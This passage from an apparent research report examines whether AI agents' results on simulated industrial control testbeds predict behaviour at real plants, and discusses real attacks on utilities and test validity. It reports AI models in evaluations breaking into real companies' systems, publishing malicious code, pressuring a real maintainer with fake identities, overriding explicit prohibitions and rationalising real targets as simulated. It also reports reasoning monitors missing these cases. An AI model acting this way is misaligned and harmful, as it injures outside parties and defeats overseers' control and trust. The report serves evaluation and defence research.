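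An agent's score therefore depends partly on what the testbed lets it see. Two laboratories could test the same model on the same PLC and process and get very different scores because only one showed the agent the heater's power. To apply either score to a real plant, evaluators would need to know what an intruder there could see. An intruder with access to the control-room screens might see more than PLCBench's standard view provides, while one who had reached only a single controller might see much less.

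The standard display takes its values directly from the simulation, so agents see the true state of the process without sensor faults or noise. This can give them an advantage over a real intruder, who might have to infer that state from the controller's own values, some of which the intruder may have altered. Zhou and colleagues also tried a less precise display on the software controller with the four linked tanks. Agents succeeded in 3 of 12 episodes with it, against 5 of 15 with the standard display, but the runs were too few and too unevenly spread across models to measure the effect.

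The result gives plant owners a reason to keep detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change settings, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. It also matters for trials of operating agents, because an agent tested with perfect readings from every pipe may do much worse at a plant with only a few working sensors.

### What the real controllers add

PLCBench is good evidence that current agents can learn to use an unfamiliar commercial controller and find values that affect a process. An agent had to deal with each device's real communication and memory layout, so its success can't be an artefact of a simplified software controller. When the control program counteracted the agent's actions, it was running in its normal cycle on real hardware.

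However, Zhou and colleagues wrote those control programs for the benchmark. A working plant's program may be much larger, with years of undocumented changes. Agents that succeeded typically needed about 42 actions, far less effort than the months or years suggested in 2019. But they faced a single controller and a small process that the researchers had described to them, so the result does not show that an agent could learn a refinery as quickly.

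PLCBench's PLCs are real, but its physical processes are simplified equations that behave the same way every time, and some are very fast. With the inlet open and the drain closed, its single tank goes from half full to 85% in about 8 seconds. The four-metre-deep waterworks tank from the earlier examples would take nearly 8 minutes. A fast process lets an agent try many ideas within an hour, which could make its score too high. It also makes overshooting easier, which could make the score too low. PLCBench's tank would take barely another second to rise from 85% to the level at which it starts to drain.

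Every episode also began with network access to the controller. The results don't measure how often an agent could gain that access, so 31.3% is not the probability of a successful attack on a plant. If an agent had a 10% chance of reaching a controller and then succeeded at GPT 5.5's benchmark rate of 79%, its overall chance of success would be about 8%.

PLCBench includes only two of Wyman's layers, the process design and the controller's own program. It has no operators, separate safety system, relief valves or physical barriers. Agents also didn't need to hide what they were doing, whereas Green and colleagues argue that a targeted attack usually has to conceal its effects long enough to prevent a response. Adding the missing layers would probably lower the success rate, but how much depends on where their limits are set. Every PLCBench goal lies below the point where the control program's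 strongest protection starts, so a separate safety system with the same limits might not have stopped an agent that stayed just under them.

*ExploitBench* (2026), which scores attacks on ordinary software in stages, similarly argues that switching off defences real users have changes the ability a test measures. PLCBench measures what an agent can do when the controller is writable and nobody is watching. Zhou and colleagues did not test equipment damage, effects across a whole plant or any of the defences they propose.

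Some of the rules made the task harder by forbidding agents to reprogram or stop the controller and requiring them to keep their traffic slow. A real intruder would not face these restrictions and might have weeks instead of an hour. An agent that failed in PLCBench might therefore succeed against a similar controller at a poorly protected plant.

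## How agents behave when they take a system to be simulated

An agent may act differently depending on whether it thinks a plant is real, and more realistic hardware does not remove this problem. Even if testers connected commercial controllers to a real tank of water, the agent might still conclude from its instructions that it is in a test. If it would behave differently at a working waterworks, the test result won't transfer.

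Realistic equipment may not help an agent tell a real facility from a simulated one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), cyber ranges commonly include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence that it is outside the simulation.

### Effects on ability and on conduct

An agent's belief that it is in a test can distort measurements of both its ability and its conduct. Ability here means what the agent can do when it tries, and conduct means what it does when it could also stop, ask or refuse.

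An agent that thinks a range is a puzzle can assume that someone designed it to have a solution, so it may keep looking for a way in long after a real intruder would have given up. That would make its score too high. A model could also hold back on purpose if it suspected that a high score would lead to restrictions, which would make its score too low. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reports deliberate underperformance in the incidents described below.

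*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) separates simulation awareness from evaluation awareness, which it examines as a model's suspicion that testers are checking its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates its misconduct. If the model thinks testers are checking its conduct, it may behave unusually well, and the test then understates its misconduct.

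Suppose an agent has to keep a town supplied with water, but a level switch keeps shutting the inlet valve. If the agent thinks the tank is simulated, it may try to override the switch. If it suspects it is being tested on whether it respects safety systems, it may leave the switch alone. Either way, the facility's owner learns little about what the agent would do on a normal shift.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

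In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had compromised the systems of real organisations. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

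All three exercises asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, but the models reacted differently to signs that they had reached something real:

- Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
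- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

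Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which these models attack real systems, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it came across anything it might mistake for a target. The search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

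In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, reasoning that the models believed their targets were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time.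 Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet ended that line of attack, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different cue: whether it thought it had permission. It took some action against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. When the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old, the figure barely changed, to about 67%, because the model already took the company to be real. A notice forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. An explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

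The research model's decision to stop, which looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### The AISI incident and its replay

AISI had a similar incident, although it had not misled its agents about internet access. It had given them access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges and reports 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the actions occurred in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

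In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no harm from the attempt. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent still appears to have decided that the developers there were part of the exercise.

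In some runs, a faulty prompt contributed to agents going out of bounds by leading them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI notes that agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In October, AISI (2026) announced the results of a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that served as Mythos 5's memory just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while another AI model generated the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the outside world.

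Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 statements to that effect added, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in 3 of 25. Yet when they stopped the model and asked, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person, even with only about four of the statements added.

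The replays started in the middle of an attack, which may have made stopping less likely. In Anthropic's own incident, a reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The AISI replays were also simulations, so a model that called them simulated was correct. This objection doesn't apply to the original run, because its maintainer was real, but there was only one such run.

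### Cheating and why the counts are minimums

An agent that leaves a range to find the answer elsewhere is cheating, whether or not it understands this, because its score no longer reflects the ability the range was built to measure. The attack on the open-source project failed, but if it had led to the hidden data, a tester who checked only whether the agent found the data would have recorded a success.

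Agents can also spoil each other's results. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. Those runs were not independent, so testers could not safely use the success rate for one attempt to calculate the chance of success over several, as in the earlier Cooling Tower example.

AISI discovered the behaviour because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then reviewed all the runs using automated searches and expert reading. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen raises the same concern about Anthropic's tests.

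Counts obtained this way are lower bounds because they include only behaviour that someone recognised. AISI is still checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Automated reviewers can also miss incidents by relying on a model's own justification. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on reasoning that treated the environment as simulated.

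Tests can also miss misconduct when runs end early. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8% of runs in a later, fully simulated test. But it reached its text limit in 153 of the 200 runs, and they think the rate could have been higher if the runs had been longer.

### How often models voice suspicion

That later test put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a clearly stated target, and recorded whether they attacked someone else. The results of the models' actions were fabricated, and the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for statements saying so.

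| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
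| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the scores don't mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, so its score may reflect limited ability. A more capable model with the same inclinations might attack.

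Apart from suspecting that results are fake, an agent may suspect that it is in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised it much more often and also attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

Models also describe their environment as a simulation during real work. The same researchers cite a figure from OpenAI, which found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. A model's statement that its environment is simulated is therefore not reliable evidence that it is.

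### Why these statements are weak evidence of motive

A model may suspect it is being tested without mentioning it. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate of unspoken suspicion is unknown.

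A model may write that a target is simulated because that conclusion lets it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, such as that the exercise must have a solution. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had simply been confused, they would probably have made some errors in the other direction. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, though they admit that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

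The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. The model's internal activity showed some hints of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic regards as inconclusive.

Changing a model's belief and watching its behaviour is a better way to test whether the belief drives the behaviour. Stronger evidence that the environment was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but hardly changed what it did. The internal research model, however, backed off in every replay when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and in none when the sentence said it was simulated. Stated belief seems to affect the internal model's behaviour far more than Mythos 5's, so evaluators would have to check each model separately.

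AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers follow what a model is doing are weakening, so monitoring agents may get harder.

### What this means for industrial tests

Neither Anthropic nor AISI describes any of these incidents as involving an industrial range. AISI says only that its cyber ranges are simulated networks that mimic real-world systems. Anthropic's exercises used fictional companies, and the real systems its models reached included web applications, cloud accounts and a software registry. The rates above therefore can't be used to predict how often an agent would misbehave in a plant. But an agent could mistake a real water tank for a simulated one for the same reasons that it mistook a real website for a simulated one.

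Good behaviour in a visibly artificial plant is weak evidence of good behaviour in a real one. An agent in PLCBench could notice how fast the tank fills, and one watching a typical testbed network could notice that the traffic repeats. If such an agent leaves a safety system alone, it may do so only because it has recognised the test. AISI acknowledges a similar limit in its own tests, where Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had affected their behaviour.

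Testers can make a simulation harder for agents to detect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. Making the same comparison for a simulated industrial system would require records from working plants, and few plants release any.

Bad conduct in a simulated plant is more informative than good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating behaviour such as flooding a simulated floor as important evidence, even if the agent knew it was harming nobody. This seems right, because models have also justified attacks on real systems by claiming the systems were simulated. Agents may still behave badly more often in simulations than in real facilities.

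An agent may also treat a real plant as an exercise. Mythos 5 began Anthropic's test in a simulated environment, which it correctly recognised as such, and kept calling its surroundings simulated after it reached the real internet. An agent operating a plant could make the same mistake if its owner trained it on a digital twin and then connected it to the plant through the same screens and labels, as might happen in a staged deployment. The agent's own notes could preserve the error. In the AISI incident, the summary that carried Mythos 5's memory forward described real people as "personas".

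Even a low rate of such mistakes could matter. If an agent at the waterworks handled 1,000 tasks a month and OpenAI's 0.76% rate applied there, it would show signs of mistaking the plant for a simulation in about eight of them. Most of those might be harmless, but an agent that opens the inlet valve fully to see how the simulation responds could flood the floor within minutes if the tank is nearly full.

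The owner could tell the agent that the plant is real, but clear prohibitions worked better in the replays than evidence of reality did. Giving the agent an acceptable way to give up may also help. When Anthropic told its research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Mythos 5 still ignored an explicit prohibition in 3 of 25 replays, though the prohibition was in its memory summary rather than in the instructions, where an operator would normally put it. A waterworks could not accept a failure rate close to that, so it would need protections such as a separate level switch that the agent cannot override.

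## What attacks on real facilities show

Attacks on working plants are the most direct check available on whether results from simulated plants carry over, but few of the public cases involve AI. Attackers have used AI models to search a water utility's office network and to write scripts for use against PLCs. No published investigation appears to have traced a physical effect at a plant to an AI agent. Older attacks by people are also useful evidence, because the attackers prepared their tools away from the plant and then found out how well the tools worked there.

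### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. It was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them AI-written malicious scripts.

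The unidentified attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write it up in Spanish. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, which included planning, writing tools and revising them when they failed. The main tool Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long, and Claude developed another from a basic program to a professional one within two days. The techniques were ordinary and publicly documented.

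After reaching the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to gather information there. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had planned to target industrial equipment or knew much about it. Claude found a server that linked the office to the control systems, identified it without having been briefed on industrial systems, and rated it a valuable target. It then made many automated attempts to log in, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems in any other way.

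Some of Dragos's conclusions go further than this evidence. Dragos says the AI tools helped develop a "viable" path to the control systems, although the only known attempt to use that path failed. It also says that Claude identified the industrial link within hours and that a person would have taken considerably longer, but it gives no measured time for a person. But Dragos also says that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that the models added no new industrial techniques.

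In Monterrey, Claude also drew an attacker's attention to an industrial target that the attacker had apparently not been looking for. A model that is poor at attacking controllers could therefore still increase the risk to a plant by pointing them out to someone who can find help elsewhere. Most range tests don't measure this. AISI, for example, tells the model from the start to attack Cooling Tower.

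### AI-written scripts and the attacks on US water systems

In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts against PLCs at American sites. The warning lists energy, water, chemicals and food among the sectors most often targeted. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying these sites and refining their tools so they can cause disruption later. The agencies list reading and changing stored values among the attackers' activities but report no physical effects.

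The agencies do not give the number of affected sites or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" but give no measurement of the reduction. The claim is plausible. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have needed to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*).

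Attackers did cause physical effects at US water systems a few weeks earlier. In late July they hit more than 30 community systems in Minnesota. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that some facilities lost pressure, flooded or had to switch to manual control. At least 12 states eventually reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

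The July attacks on water systems are weak evidence about AI. Sabin writes that the device in the agencies' August warning had played a key role in those attacks, but Avertium's *Coordinated attack on Rockwell MicroLogix PLCs disrupts water systems across 7 states* cites the FBI and EPA as saying that the attackers targeted another manufacturer's controllers. CyberScoop also points out that the warning does not mention the water campaign. The security company LevelBlue (2026) notes that attackers do not always need advanced industrial malware to disrupt a plant.

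The July attacks are better evidence of how much the outcome depends on equipment that a testbed may leave out. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the town's water tower kept the supply going after one of these attacks shut down the plant. The town in the earlier waterworks example draws 20 litres a second, so a tower holding 400 cubic metres would supply it for more than five hours. If a test ends when the pumps stop, the attacker gets the same score whether or not the town has a tower.

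### Abilities seen in tests and in real intrusions

Most of the abilities that attackers have so far obtained from AI in the field belong to the early stages of an industrial attack.

| Ability | Seen in tests | Seen in real intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Searching an office network | Yes | Yes, in Monterrey, under a person's direction |
| Writing tools and fixing them after a failure | Yes | Yes, in Monterrey |
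| Recognising industrial systems without a briefing | Yes | Yes, in Monterrey |
| Getting from the office into the control network | Yes | One known attempt, which failed |
| Reading or changing values in a PLC | Yes | Reported for AI-written scripts, but not for an agent acting alone |
| Holding a process in a harmful state | Yes, in small simulated processes | No known case |
| Overcoming staff who respond | Little evidence | No known case |

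The gaps in the right-hand column could mean that the later stages are harder at real plants, that few attackers have tried them, or that nobody has discovered or published the cases. The Monterrey campaign ended in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and months before PLCBench, so the attacker used weaker models than those that now do best in tests.

The failure in Monterrey is weak evidence that range scores overstate success at real facilities. If Cooling Tower's success rate of three in ten also held at real utilities, an attempt would fail 70% of the time. If the true rate were 3%, an attempt would fail 97% of the time. One failure is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower rate (0.97 / 0.7). Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 58% confident in the lower one. A run of at least ten independent failures would favour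 the lower rate by more than 20 to 1.

Even ten failures like this one would be hard to interpret. Claude's attempt depended on whether it could guess a password, and a good password stops a strong model as well as a weak one. The same model might have got into a neighbouring utility that had never changed its default password, but that success wouldn't have confirmed the range score either, because it would also have depended on the password.

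The Monterrey attempt also differed from a range test in the model, the tools and the amount of human help. The intrusion got through the office network but no further than the boundary with the control systems, whereas the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing parts of Cooling Tower. This fits the earlier point that real office networks can be easier to break into than simulated ones, but help from the human attacker may explain the difference just as well.

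### Ukraine in 2016 and Triton in 2017

Attackers also have a transfer problem, because they usually have to build their tools before they can try them on the target. In December 2016, attackers caused a blackout at a substation in Kyiv using malware that Dragos calls CRASHOVERRIDE. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) describes it as the first publicly known malware designed to affect the operation of a power grid. The attackers were in the office network by October and reached the control network in early December, about two weeks before the blackout.

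The malware that caused a blackout in Kyiv worked only if the attackers gave it a module that matched the communication protocol of the victim's equipment. Slowik notes that some of the protocols it used are common in Europe but not in North America, where grid operators typically use a different one. In 2017, Dragos had not confirmed that a module for the North American protocol existed. The malware would therefore probably have done nothing at many American substations without further work. Similarly, PLCBench found that agents that did well on two makes of controller often could not communicate with the other two.

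The attack caused only a brief blackout, which Slowik calls "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could have done. Attackers had also cut power in Ukraine a year earlier, without malware that operated the equipment semi-autonomously, and SecurityWeek reports that those outages lasted up to six hours.

Analysts disagree about whether the attackers wanted more than a blackout. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) suggested that the attack might have been "more of a proof of concept", since the attackers apparently did not use some of the malware's functions. Dragos later concluded that the blackout was probably only the first step. The attackers had also tried and failed to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when something goes wrong on the grid. If they had succeeded, a fault after operators restored the power could have damaged the equipment.

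How well the attackers' tool transferred to a real grid depends on which reading is right. If they wanted a demonstration, it worked about as intended, but if they wanted to destroy equipment, its most important part failed. Neither reading comes from the attackers, and the evidence changed over time. In 2017, Dragos could not confirm that the component aimed at the relays existed, although the antivirus company ESET had reported it.

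In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed the Triton malware on the plant's safety instrumented system. Some safety controllers entered a fail-safe state and shut down the process, and the owner then investigated and found the malware. FireEye, a security company that responded to the incident, concluded with moderate confidence that the intruders had been developing a way to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident. It reasoned that they had easier ways to stop the plant if that was all they wanted.

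FireEye also inferred that the intruders had built and tested their tool in advance, which would have required equipment not widely available. If so, they had something like a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, but it did not prepare them for how the safety system would react at the plant. Likewise, an AI agent's success against a real controller in a laboratory would not show what would happen when that controller is part of a particular plant.

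These two cases don't show how often tools fail when attackers move them to a real plant, because both became public after something visible happened, and a tool that worked quietly might never have been discovered. But the Saudi shutdown does show that a failed attack can still stop a plant.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that produces both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, says the plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska considers the attackers' aim purely destructive. The attackers permanently damaged some industrial devices but caused no power cuts, according to SecurityWeek.

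In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The intruders studied its network for about a week and then stopped several controllers, shutting down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began recovery while the intruders were still active, and restored the controllers from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity.

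The tests described so far would represent this attack poorly. The intruders halted production by stopping controllers, which PLCBench forbids. They also got in through a private mobile network that connected the plant to an unrelated wind farm. A range that reproduced only the plant's own networks would have left this route out. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first known use of such a route in a real attack.

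The quick recovery shows how much operators and backups can matter. On a range without them, the turbine would have stayed off until the test ended. The intruders failed in some of their attempts to connect, most likely because they had not studied the equipment well enough. CERT Polska describes part of the attack as automated but does not mention AI.

Analysts also disagree about who attacked the Polish sites. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to a different group. A formal attribution to the security service followed in July, but CERT Polska did not extend it to the second plant. The limited damage suggests that the targets were difficult if the attackers were experienced at attacking power grids, but it may mostly reflect inexperience if they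 were new to industrial systems.

### Which attacks become public

The second Polish attack nearly went unrecognised. Maintenance was under way at the plant, so staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and the analysis took more than three months. The intruders had damaged or reset the devices they used, and restoring the controllers had erased their logs. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its records through a reset.

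Even when victims recognise an attack, they may not disclose it. According to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*, Minnesota law keeps individual reports of cyberattacks private. Only four of the more than 30 affected systems had been publicly identified, and those were known because their cities disclosed the effects themselves.

Selective reporting can badly distort a success rate. Suppose attackers use AI in 200 intrusions at utilities and disrupt a plant in 20 of them, a success rate of 10%. If the public learns of 16 of the 20 disruptions but only nine of the 180 failures, the record will contain 25 cases and show a success rate of 64%. Missing cases can also make the rate too low. An intruder who gains control of a plant and waits has succeeded, but the case won't appear in the record if the plant's owner doesn't notice.

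An attacker's use of AI is even easier to miss than the attack itself. A plant's logs show connections and commands, but usually not whether a person or a model produced them. Investigators know what Claude did in Monterrey because Gambit recovered the scripts and other material from the attack. CERT Polska had to work mainly from damaged devices and network records, so the lack of any mention of AI in its account is only weak evidence that the attackers did not use it.

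Many of the people who report attacks have an interest in how serious the attacks seem. Dragos's analysis of the Monterrey case concludes that utilities need monitoring and detection as well as prevention, and Dragos sells products for both monitoring and detection. The advice could still be right, and Dragos was more restrained about AI than it might have been. Officials may also have an interest in how serious attacks seem. The Record quotes a senior Polish minister as saying that the December attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, but that claim is much harder to check than a report of an actual outage.

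Repeated reports can make a single case look like several. In one case, an attacker broke into a Mexican water utility and tried but failed to reach a control system. Dragos analysed the attack, SecurityWeek covered it using that analysis, and the OECD's database of AI incidents lists it as *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). The OECD entry's AI-generated summary describes the attackers as using AI to plan and carry out an attack on the utility between December and February. Those are the dates of the wider campaign. Dragos dates the break-in at the utility to January and found that the attacker had not originally been looking for industrial systems.

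## The evidence needed to infer from a simulated plant to a real one

Known attacks on real plants are too few, and too selectively reported, to show how well an agent's score in a simulated plant predicts what it would do at a working one. Evaluators therefore have to combine several kinds of partial evidence. A similar problem arises in designing exams and in licensing pilots and nuclear operators partly on simulators, because results on an artificial task decide what someone may do elsewhere. Evaluators could borrow methods from both fields, although some of the assumptions behind those methods don't hold for an attacking agent.

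### From a score to a claim

The testing theorist Michael Kane holds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Samuel Messick had earlier described validity similarly, as a judgement about what scores mean and how people use them. Kane proposes stating the claim, listing the steps from the score to the claim, and finding evidence for each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, names four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

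The claim that "this model could disrupt a typical small water utility" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify the model's scaffold or budget. "Disrupt" might mean freezing one controller or leaving a town without water for a day, and "could" might mean once in a hundred attempts or most of the time. "Typical" has no meaning until the population of utilities is defined. A testable version might be that the model, with a given scaffold, 100 million tokens and access to the office network, would cut off the water for at least eight hours in one attempt out of ten at a randomly chosen utility serving fewer than 10,000 people.

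The evidence for this claim could be that a version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, in three of ten attempts.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The three runs really reached the goal | Records that do not rely on the agent's own account |
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well in further runs and in close variants of the range | More runs, and some variants |
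| Extrapolation | The model would do about as well at real small utilities | Comparisons between the range and those utilities |
| Implications | The success rate is high enough to justify a decision | An estimate of the cost of each possible mistake |

Outsiders can't easily check even the scoring step if an evaluation reports only a count of completions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a lack of item-level data worsens the validity problems of AI benchmarks. For a cyber range, the equivalent would be a log of each run, from which outsiders might learn that a successful attack used a route that exists only in the simulation.

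Extrapolation is the weakest of the four steps for almost every test in a simulated plant. Kane warned that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. A perfect record of what happened in Cooling Tower would therefore be no evidence that Cooling Tower resembles a waterworks.

### When sound results do not join up

Evaluators might hope to cover the whole route from office to valve by combining studies that each cover part of it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows why this can fail even if every study is sound. The paper writes the principle like this:

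Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even when the evidence for each of two inferences is good enough for its intended use, the evidence for making them in sequence may not be. To join them, Reynolds requires a match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence that connects them where they differ.

In Booz Allen's tests, Claude Opus 5 took full control of an office network in every attempt. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 reached and held a harmful physical state in 79% of episodes. Multiplying these rates doesn't give the chance of getting from an office computer to a flooded floor. The studies tested different models, and Booz Allen's tests ended with control of office computers, while PLCBench began with access to a controller. Neither covered the boundary between the office and control networks, where the only known attempt in Monterrey failed.

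Testers could close part of this gap by measuring how often a given model crosses the boundary. They would still need to run the whole sequence at least sometimes, because a model that has used most of its tokens to cross the boundary has fewer left to act on the process and may already have set off alarms.

More runs of the same test don't help with a related problem that Reynolds takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that emeralds are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The three successes in Cooling Tower likewise fit several descriptions, such as that the model can attack industrial networks, that it can attack undefended networks, or that it can attack networks with well-known flaws. These descriptions fit every run in Cooling Tower but lead to different predictions about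 a well-maintained utility with someone monitoring it. A run against a defended version of the range could distinguish between them.

Companies have already overreached in this way in another field, advertising AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations based on how the tools were built. As Reynolds recounts, a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### What reviews of AI benchmarks found

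Few AI benchmarks are published with the evidence needed to extrapolate from their results to real settings. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, but 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting and 32% with human performance. Sixteen percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

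These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). They also describe benchmarks in general up to 2024. There is no equivalent count for industrial ranges.

Two of the review's recommendations apply directly to ranges, and the first is about how designers choose test items. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on material that happened to be available, and another 27% relied on it partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at harder arithmetic. A range built from free factory scenes and whatever controllers the laboratory owns has the same weakness.

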